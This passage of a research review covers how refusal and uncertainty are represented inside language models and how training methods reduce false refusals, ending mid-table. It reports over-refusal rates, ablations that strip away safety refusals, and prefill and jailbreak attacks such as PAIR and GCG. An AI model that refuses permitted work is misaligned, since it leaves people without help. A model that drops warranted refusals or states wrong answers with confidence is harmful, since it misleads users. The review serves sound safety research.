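Refusals concerning crime and hate speech almost disappeared, while refusal rates for unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing requests were mostly still around 30% to 50%. So a model can lose most of its safety refusals and still decline some questions it cannot answer. But the side effect was large, because Gemma lost more than half of its warranted refusals in the latter three categories.

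The loss is larger than the cosines alone would suggest. If the removed direction had a cosine of about 0.30 with the "unsupported" direction, as the general safety direction does, removing it left 95% of the "unsupported" direction's length. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, likewise found that two directions at right angles do not necessarily have independent effects. Later layers can combine their signals, so weakening one may be enough to make the model answer instead of refusing.

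The result also depends on how researchers estimate the direction. In another test by Joad and colleagues, removing the direction for any single category changed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, whereas removing a direction based on all 11 categories had a much broader effect. They conclude that refusals in different categories have some of their representation in common but also differ. To find the common part, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of simpler features. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each category, and nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists.

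### Refusing because of harm and because of ignorance

Other researchers have compared safety refusals with abstention directly, but their estimates of the overlap differ widely.

For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in each group asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. Another asks for something it should not provide, such as private information about a real person. The other two are similar requests that it should answer. In six models, the cosine similarity between the "cannot know" and "should not provide" directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

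Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also used matched prompts but changed only the phrase that made abstention appropriate, for example by replacing a real novel with an invented one. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and safety was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguous questions and 0.09 for ambiguous questions and safety. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), the direction for recognizing that a question has no possible answer had a cosine of just 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals.

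These results may reflect different stages of the same process. Son and colleagues kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so both of their directions include the act of refusing. Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model should abstain, regardless of what it did, so their directions may mostly reflect the reason for abstaining. The reasons could then be nearly separate even though the act of refusing is largely shared.

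Son and colleagues found a similar sequence within the models. The shared direction was strongest in the early to middle layers, and the two reasons for refusing differed sharply only near the final layers. There, one reason was associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy", and the other with words about what is currently available. They describe this as first committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason.

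A simple classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their safe counterparts could also tell whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on missing knowledge did worse in the other direction, judging safety with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Weakening one direction can have a visible side effect even when its cosine with another is small. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall such a character, and it gave no name. After they weakened the safety direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Weakening the direction associated with ambiguous questions made the model abstain less often when it lacked knowledge but hardly changed its safety refusals. Itai and colleagues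 warn that an intervention meant to reduce excessive abstention may also weaken safety.

### Judging harm and refusing

A model can refuse a safe request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or it can represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of the second kind of refusal.

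Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and again a few formatting tokens later, just before the answer begins. At the first point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the second, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. Safe requests that the model wrongly refused tended to lie with the harmless requests at the first point and with the refused ones at the second. Harmful requests that it answered showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the paper reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

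Strengthening either direction made models refuse safe requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They described a user's request, such as making a cake, and asked the models whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The models normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

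A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, so the test may undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the direction mostly triggers the wording of refusals and may not represent a decision to decline. This weakens the evidence about refusal but not the evidence that the model represents harmfulness separately.

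The separation also appears in newer models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In that model, the harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a $d'$ of 5.0, so the two groups hardly overlapped.

Because the judgment of harm is separate from refusal, developers may be able to reduce false refusals by tying the two more closely together, without raising the threshold for refusal. But training that acts only on refusal could produce a model that still represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal judgment of harm. That judgment doesn't protect anyone unless something else uses it. They built a detector that does,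 and on Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety model.

### True and false refusals

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) points out that early studies of refusal directions did not distinguish warranted refusals from false ones, and it derives a separate vector for false refusals. Joad and colleagues compared the two directions in Gemma. They derived the false-refusal direction by contrasting safe prompts that Gemma refused with safe prompts that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for warranted refusals and 0.39 with a reference direction built from XSTest.

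Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a partial overlap of 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or labeling the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". Warranted refusals shared a direction across tasks, while false refusals stayed close to other examples of their own task and varied in direction by task.

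Removing the general refusal direction therefore reduced warranted refusals more than false ones. Corrections specific to each task eliminated the false refusals and still affected the warranted ones, but less. The warranted and false refusals came from different datasets, so some of the measured separation between them may reflect differences in wording between the datasets.

If the pattern holds more widely, a developer can reduce false refusals on translation with little effect on how the model responds to a direct request for a weapon. That training might also do little to reduce false refusals on other tasks. Training the model against refusing in general would reduce more of them, but it would also weaken warranted refusals.

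### Being unsure and sounding unsure

A model's internal uncertainty is similarly distinct from the hedges that express it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, measured both in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

For the expression, another language model scored how unsure each answer sounded. For the internal state, the researchers asked the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed the entropy

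$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning $i$. If ten answers all name the same city, the entropy is 0. If five name one city and five another, it is 0.69. They call this semantic uncertainty.

The researchers then computed a direction by subtracting the models' average activations on questions they answered confidently from their average on questions they answered with doubt. Strengthening this direction made the models sound less sure, and weakening it had the opposite effect. A direction computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, so it seems to be a general control for how unsure the models sound.

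That control followed semantic uncertainty only loosely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, all sets of short factual questions. The method exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because a model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very unsure but has a measured semantic uncertainty near zero. The opposite mismatch matters most for readers. It occurs when the model gives a different answer each time and states each one confidently, and many of those answers were wrong. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, adding the hedging score to semantic uncertainty improved predictions of which answers were wrong.

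Ji and colleagues also adjusted the direction while the model answered, to make its wording match its semantic uncertainty. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Declined to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

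The share of correct answers fell by about two percentage points, and the models stated far fewer wrong answers with confidence. Llama's average hedging score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on wrong answers but only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right ones. Its hedging therefore distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than before.

The same control could also harm readers. If training makes a model express less doubt without changing its semantic uncertainty, its answers will vary as much as before, but it will stop warning readers. Recognizing that a question is unanswerable is also only loosely linked to responding accordingly. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, the directions for the two had a cosine of only 0.40.

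None of these studies compares the direction for hedging with the direction for safety refusals. The closest evidence concerns abstention, in which the model declines to answer, as it does in a refusal. A model that hedges with "probably" still answers, so an update that removes hedges may affect safety refusals less than the abstention results suggest, but nobody has tested this.

### From steering to training

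Most of these experiments used models with three to nine billion parameters, many of them released in 2024 or earlier. Larger models may represent different kinds of caution more distinctly, or use several redundant mechanisms that an analysis of a single direction would miss.

Steering is also cruder than training. Most of these experiments steered the model the same way on every prompt, which was bound to affect its responses to both safe and harmful requests. Training can change how a model responds to one kind of prompt and not another, so its effects could be more selective, as long as the model has to distinguish the two kinds to fit the training examples.

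None of these experiments establishes that training against over-caution moves a model along any of these directions. The training might instead change which prompts activate a direction, or how later layers respond to it. A direct test would record the directions for harmfulness, refusal and hedging before and after such training and compare how they changed. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* shows that such tracking is feasible by following harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3 7B.

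The closest existing evidence is a fine-tuning result from Zhao and colleagues, who suggest that fine-tuning often acts on surface signals of refusal shared across categories, without changing the more specific judgments of harm. If so, training a model out of one kind of false refusal could weaken its warranted refusals in other categories, even though it still represents harmful and harmless requests differently.

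Son and colleagues trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge, and found that the order of training mattered. Models kept their general abilities and factual accuracy when they learned the knowledge refusals first, but both dropped substantially when the safety refusals came first. Order may also matter when developers remove the two kinds of caution.

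## Reducing false refusals and what happens to refusals of harmful requests

Measurements of a model's activations can suggest whether false refusals and refusals of harmful requests will fall together, but testing this requires training a model and giving it both safe and harmful requests. Researchers have done this with several methods, and many report that false refusals fell sharply while the model still refused harmful requests. How strong this evidence is depends on what they compared and how obvious the harmful requests were.

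Chen and colleagues further trained finished chat models that already refused too much, as a developer revising a product would. Most other studies started with a model that had little or no safety training and compared two ways of adding it. Those studies test whether a developer can avoid creating over-caution, which may be easier than removing it later.

### Simple corrections

Simple corrections for needless refusals often reduce warranted refusals too, though usually by much less. One such correction, SCANS, leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead steers its activations while it answers, toward or away from refusal depending on how a classifier labels the prompt. Lu and colleagues applied SCANS to three models that had just gone through ordinary safety training. They tested the models on 1,319 safe prompts from OR-Bench and 938 harmful prompts from five collections, and used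 an automatic judge to decide which responses to the harmful prompts were safe.

| Model | Safe prompts answered, before | With steering | Safe responses to harmful prompts, before | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 87% | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 50% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 86% | 93% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues tuned the steering strength to keep safety close to that of other methods, so these losses partly reflect that choice.

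This intervention looks like better discrimination when the safe prompts come from OR-Bench, but like a plain threshold shift when they come from XSTest. If every safe response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, Llama 3's $d'$ rises from 1.7 to 2.3 with OR-Bench. With XSTest, where the share of safe questions answered rose only from 79% to 84%, $d'$ goes from 2.3 to 2.2.

Chen and colleagues tested SCANS and three other published corrections on Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. In 11 of the 12 combinations of correction and model, the share of safe responses fell on both of their test sets of harmful requests, though never by more than 3.5 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning on their mixture of 500 refusals and helpful answers produced a safer model than the published corrections in 11 of 12 comparisons on both sets.

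But adding safe prompts to the training data doesn't always help. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's safe questions to ordinary safety training. The share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% in Qwen2.5 7B, stayed at 59% in Llama 3 and fell from 72% to 69% in the smallest model.

### Separating safe and harmful prompts inside the model

Because updates spread between prompts that a model processes alike, Lu and colleagues pull safe and harmful prompts apart before safety training begins. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 250 safe questions from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. It takes each prompt's activations at a middle layer and computes their cosine similarity to those of other prompts. Training then minimizes, for each prompt,

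$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{n} e^{\gamma a_n (s_n-m)}\cdot\sum_{p} e^{-\gamma a_p (s_p-(1-m))}\Big].$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity to a prompt of the same kind and $s_n$ the similarity to a prompt of the other kind. The researchers set $m$ to 0.25, so the loss raises similarities within a group toward 0.75 and lowers similarities between groups toward 0.25. The weights $a_p$ and $a_n$ grow with the distance from these targets and are zero for pairs that already meet them, and $\gamma$ is a constant. Later layers stay frozen during this stage. The model then goes through ordinary safety training on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

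After refinement, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts instead of 34%, and Llama 3 answered 85% instead of 59%. The share of harmful prompts they responded to safely fell by one percentage point to 94% for Qwen2.5 7B and by two points to 91% for Llama 3, which could be chance. The smallest model improved from 72% to 83% on safe prompts and from 72% to 81% on harmful ones. The harmful prompts include some common jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Because Lu and colleagues report one combined score for harmful prompts, a larger loss on jailbreaks could go unnoticed.

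The researchers also try to prove that separating the activations limits how far an update on one prompt carries over to another, but the proof fails at a late step, which replaces a quantity in an upper bound with a smaller one. Their measurements support the claim better, since with 25 prompts of each kind, the carry-over between harmful prompts and safe ones that look harmful was substantially lower after refinement.

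Refinement reduced general ability. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and from 56% to 51% on a harder set of science questions. Chen and colleagues got less favorable results when they applied contrastive refinement to their three chat models. False refusals fell in all three, but so did the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, which dropped from 99.8% to 96.5% on one test set for Llama 2 7B. Lu and colleagues designed the method for models that have not yet had safety training, which may explain part of the difference.

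Chen and colleagues' own method, refusal-orthogonal training, works mainly on the updates. They first compute the gradient for each harmful training example, which gives the change in weights that would most quickly make its refusal more likely. These gradients resemble one another, so ten directions capture most of them. Let the columns of $V$ be those ten directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. When the model trains on a helpful answer to a harmless prompt that looks harmful, the method replaces the gradient $g$ with

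$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

This removes the part of the update that lies along the refusal directions. If there were only one such direction, (1, 0), and the gradient were (3, 4), training would use (0, 4). The model still learns to answer the safe prompt, but without moving along the main directions in which it learns to refuse harmful ones. To first order, the update therefore does not change that part of its refusal training.

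The protection works in only one direction, because gradients from harmful prompts are left unchanged and can still push similar safe prompts toward refusal. To counter this, the researchers add a contrastive loss at the last layer, similar to that of Lu and colleagues.

They trained on the same 500 examples as in plain fine-tuning. The table compares both methods with the original models on OR-Bench's hard safe prompts and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 misuse requests.

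| Model | Safe prompts answered: original | Plain fine-tuning | Refusal-orthogonal | Safe responses to harmful prompts: original | Plain fine-tuning | Refusal-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 58% | 70% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 66% | 77% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20% | 59% | 73% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

On a second collection of harmful prompts, Gemma improved from 97.5% to 98.8%, Llama 2 13B stayed at 99.8%, and Llama 2 7B fell from 99.8% to 98.6%. For the two Llama models, plain fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the gain on safe prompts. The two halves of the new method, the projection and the contrastive loss, each contribute to the rest. Llama 2 7B answered 72% of the safe prompts with the projection alone and 69% with the contrastive loss alone.

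Llama 2 7B also improved on safe prompts from a source that the training data did not use. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words, it answered 97%, up from 76%.

Chen and colleagues found that training only a block of middle layers worked about as well as training every layer, while training only the early or only the late layers left many more false refusals. In Llama 2 7B, the representations of harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes formed visibly separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. These results fit the idea that the model has the information needed to tell the prompts apart, but some of it is lost in the later layers.

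### Changing the training examples

A developer can also change the training data instead of the algorithm. Suppose the safety data includes a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse other requests that share its harmless parts, such as the cabinet, the documents and the phrase "explain the steps". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls these parts refusal triggers and uses GPT‑4o to turn each harmful request into a safe training prompt, removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. The example becomes a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally, paired with a helpful answer.

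The experiments compare the effects of adding 248 such matched prompts or adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions to the same set of harmful prompts with refusals. In the table, the safe prompts come from OR-Bench and the harmful ones from SORRY-Bench.

| Model and training | Safe prompts refused, ordinary data | Matched data | Harmful prompts answered, ordinary data | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
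| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 99.9% | 59.2% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 99.6% | 51.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 57.1% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning, under attack | 99.9% | 55.3% | 18.2% | 25.1% |

The harmful rates in the last row come from a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer so that the model seems to have already agreed. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models are "uncensored" versions that answered more than 85% of the harmful prompts before safety training.

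Matched prompts reduced false refusals by 41 to 48 percentage points but increased harmful answers in every row. Harmful answers also increased on the study's two other harmful test sets in all four settings. Of these methods, this one most clearly reduced warranted refusals along with false ones.

Matched data still did more than shift the model's refusal threshold. Llama 3 fine-tuned with ordinary data refused the safe OR-Bench prompts slightly more often than the harmful SORRY-Bench ones. It also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, compared with 1% when fine-tuned with matched data. Almost any change would have improved such an indiscriminate model, so the comparison overstates the method's benefit. The study also detects refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so some of the additional "harmful answers" may be safe replies that don't use those phrases.

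Another experiment varied how closely the matched prompts resembled the harmful ones. When GPT‑4o paraphrased them and dropped a detail, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, and answers to harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. A developer using this method would have to trade one kind of error off against the other.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the answers instead of the prompts. A refusal used in training typically has a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. The researchers took models with no previous instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. They kept the harmful prompts the same and varied which parts of the refusal they included. The table shows results on XSTest's safe questions and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests.

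| Training answer to harmful prompts | Safe questions answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe questions answered, Mistral 7B | Harmful requests answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reason | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

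A Llama model trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained only on reasons gave instructions for the balloon, and when asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

Warranted refusals weakened a little. On AdvBench, a second set of direct harmful requests, Llama answered 2% of requests with or without the refusal sentence, while Mistral went from 1% to 4%. On AdvBench and XSTest combined, Llama's $d'$ rose from about 1.8 to 2.6, but Mistral's rose only from about 2.3 to 2.4. Most of Mistral's improvement on safe questions could therefore come from a higher threshold for refusing.

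The models showed no further loss of caution on adversarial prompts. On four benchmarks of jailbreak-style requests, Llama's average compliance was 21% with full refusals and 20% with reasons only, and Mistral's was 16% and 15%.

Two further experiments help explain why the refusal sentence matters. In the first, Kim and Kim added it only to the roughly 51 training answers whose prompts contained the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of safe questions containing that word, down from 88%, but its answer rate for safe questions about drugs, killing and stealing stayed about the same. In the second, they replaced the opening refusal sentence with "Thank you for asking!" in every answer. Although the new opening isn't a refusal, the model answered only 44% of XSTest's safe questions, nearly as few as with the refusal sentence.

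Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening encourages the model to react to single words. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the share answered to 55%, well below the 71% for reasons alone. These edits changed which requests the model refused, as well as how it worded its refusals.

The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning, when the researchers put two examples of safe responses in the prompt. Removing the refusal sentence from those examples raised the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama answered from 52% to 81%, and raised its compliance with MaliciousInstruct from 3% to 6%.

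### Changing the reward

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice that a question that sounds alarming is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that the reasoning often just justifies a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning mostly stayed harmless, and when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

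Their remedy is to reward the model for considering how it would comply and then giving a safe answer anyway. On harmful prompts, an automatic classifier $M$ scores the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ for harmfulness, from 0 to 1. The two parts earn separate rewards:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y).$$

Because of the cap, reasoning that scores above 0.3 for harmfulness earns no extra reward. On harmless prompts, the model earns a reward for helpfulness. Kim and Kumar hope that practice in following both interpretations of a prompt will make the model better at distinguishing a dangerous request from an ambiguous one.

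Each reward applies only to its own part of the text. When the researchers instead applied the sum of both rewards to everything the model wrote, its reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers became less helpful.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its safety under two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG. PAIR has another language model keep rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. GCG uses the target model's gradients to find a string of text that gets it to comply. They measured false refusals with ambiguous but harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, a benchmark that covers weapons and public safety.

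Kim and Kumar combine the safety and helpfulness rates into one score, the square root of the average of their squares. It was 0.930 for their model and 0.892 for the same model trained with a reward on the answer alone. For a given average of the two rates, the score is higher when they are further apart. A model with 100% on safety and 80% on helpfulness would score 0.906, more than a model with 90% on both. A higher score therefore doesn't establish that the model still refuses harmful requests as often.

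A prefill attack provides more direct evidence. Another model wrote several sentences of harmful reasoning, and the tested model had to continue from them. In this test, at least, the method made the model safer. Its answers had an average safety score of 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts and 0.815 on another, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 after training on the answer reward alone. Qwen3 32B, a much larger open model, scored 0.752 and 0.659.

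The method moves some of the risk from the model's answers to its reasoning. In one example, the model works through how to obtain someone's private images and threaten that person, then declines to help. A developer would have to hide such reasoning from users.

OpenAI's safe-completions approach also changes the reward, and it addresses a weakness of refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same details of a circuit that ignites fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to decide whether to refuse a request, gave full specifications for one wording and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Neither response suits a question that could come from either a fireworks technician or a bomb maker.

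Under safe-completions, one reward model scores how safe the answer is, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose full specifications score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1. An answer that explains which safety standards apply and what to ask the manufacturer might score 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the third answer. The helpfulness score also counts safe alternatives, so the model can earn a reward when it declines.

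OpenAI changed what content it allows at the same time. Its policy had been based on whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and is now based on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. A question about car thieves' most effective methods can now get a broad overview, but a user who announces a plan to hurt someone should still get a refusal. Some drop in refusals is therefore intended, so the relevant measure is how often the model gives an unsafe answer.

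Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and automatic graders scored the answers. The version trained with safe-completions gave safer answers than the other version to dual-use prompts, whose purpose is unclear. The two were similarly safe on benign prompts and on malicious prompts overall, but the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

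People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, versus 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

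OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the company used the method for both the reasoning and chat models in GPT‑5. These studies don't report that any of the other five methods reached a widely used product.

### Whether the trade-off is avoidable

The table gives one result for each method. Each arrow points from the comparison model's result to that of the model trained with the method, and a dash means the main results do not include separate figures for attacks.

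| Method and model | Compared with | Safe requests answered | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Same measure, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive refinement, Llama 3 8B | Ordinary safety training | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | – |
| Refusal-orthogonal training, Llama 2 7B | The model before training | 26% → 77% | 96% → 96% | – |
| Matched safe prompts, Llama 3 8B (attack: Llama 2 7B) | Ordinary safe prompts | 0.2% → 41% | 99% → 92% | 82% → 75% |
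| Reasons only, Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons with a refusal sentence | 39% → 71% | 98% → 94% | 79% → 80% |
| Competing rewards, 1.5B model | Reward on the answer alone | Combined score for both errors: 0.89 → 0.93 | In the combined score | 0.87 → 0.90 |
| Safe-completions, model similar to o4-mini | Training to refuse | More helpful in 53% of pairs, less in 30% | 87% → 90% | – |

A threshold shift alone can't explain the first four rows. The calculated $d'$ rose from 1.7 to 2.4 for contrastive refinement, from 1.1 to 2.5 for refusal-orthogonal training, from −0.8 to 1.2 for matched prompts and from 1.8 to 2.1 for reasons only. The test sets differ too much to rank the methods by these values, but each model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In three of the four rows the model also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests, so its threshold probably moved as well.

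All six methods also train on harmful prompts, either by including examples of warranted refusals or safe responses, or by rewarding safe answers. None of these studies tests training only on complaints about false refusals, as a developer in a hurry might do. The results therefore support only the claim that a developer can avoid most of the trade-off by training on both harmless and harmful requests.

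A small drop in refusals of blatant requests may also come with a larger drop on borderline ones. On Chen and colleagues' second harmful test set, refusal-orthogonal training lowered Llama 2 7B's safe responses from 99.8% to 98.6%. In the two-curve model, that is a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. The same shift would lower a 60% refusal rate on borderline requests to 33%. This estimate is rough because it depends on a handful of unsafe answers, and JailbreakBench showed no change.

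Only OpenAI reports separate results for requests with unclear intent, and safe-completions improved safety most on these requests. That is encouraging, since training against over-caution probably affects them most. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the experiments, though, because OpenAI used private ChatGPT conversations and models it trained for the comparison.

Researchers have mostly tried the other five methods on open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. Larger models may already be better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. If so, these methods would reduce false refusals less, and perhaps also weaken refusals of harmful requests less.

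Most of the tests also score one request at a time. Someone who wants the details of the firing circuit could ask for an overview, then for a list of components, then for help reading a data sheet. Each answer might be safe by itself, but together they could supply what the model would have withheld if asked directly. A method that replaces refusals with partial help gives such a person more information, so it especially needs testing in long conversations.

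## What happens to honest uncertainty

Warranted caution includes being honest about what the model doesn't know, as well as refusing harmful requests. Training can change that honesty in three places.

Suppose a user asks when a village school in Portugal opened. If asked ten times, the model would answer 1931 four times and six other years once each. This spread reflects its internal estimate, in which no year is close to certain. Its stated confidence is how sure its answer sounds, as in "1931", "probably 1931" or "1931, but I'd put that at 40%". It can also abstain by not naming a year.

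Ji and colleagues found that a model's wording follows its internal estimate only loosely, so training may change one without the other. If training removes the word "probably" but the model's answers still vary across repeated samples, a developer can recover the warning by teaching the model to report that variation. If training makes the model give the same answer, such as 1931, ten times out of ten, and that answer is no more likely to be right than before, repeated sampling no longer reveals the doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) similarly distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, and behavior such as hedging or declining.

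### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into $M$ groups, called bins, by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

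For example, a model might give 200 answers, 120 with 90% confidence and 80 with 70% confidence. If it gets 96 of the first group right (80%) and 40 of the second (50%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points.

ECE can fall even if the model gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as one of Leng and colleagues' tests showed. In the example, ECE would fall to 9 if training raised accuracy by five points in both bins and left confidence unchanged. Researchers therefore often add AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than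 every wrong one. The gain in accuracy in the example would raise AUROC from 0.67 to 0.68.

ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins, so small differences between papers mean little.

### Before and after preference training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT‑4 contains the best-known early comparison of a model's calibration before and after training on human feedback. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recount, base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training makes them less so, even when accuracy improves. That evidence is now old, and developers have published little to replace it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT‑5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

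Most newer evidence therefore comes from models with public weights. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured the internal estimate in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Like Ji and colleagues, they sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, but they used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Versions trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

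Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%. It could predict text better by moving probability away from its favorite answers, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Preference training rewards the answer that raters choose and has no comparable correction. But preference training isn't the only cause of miscalibration. Base models also became less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering, perhaps because they could not predict where the reasoning would lead.

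*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three kinds of further training on the same data, starting from the released version of Qwen3‑4B. It measured the model's confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For open questions, it asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over seven tests.

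| Further training | Accuracy | ECE, in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.806 |
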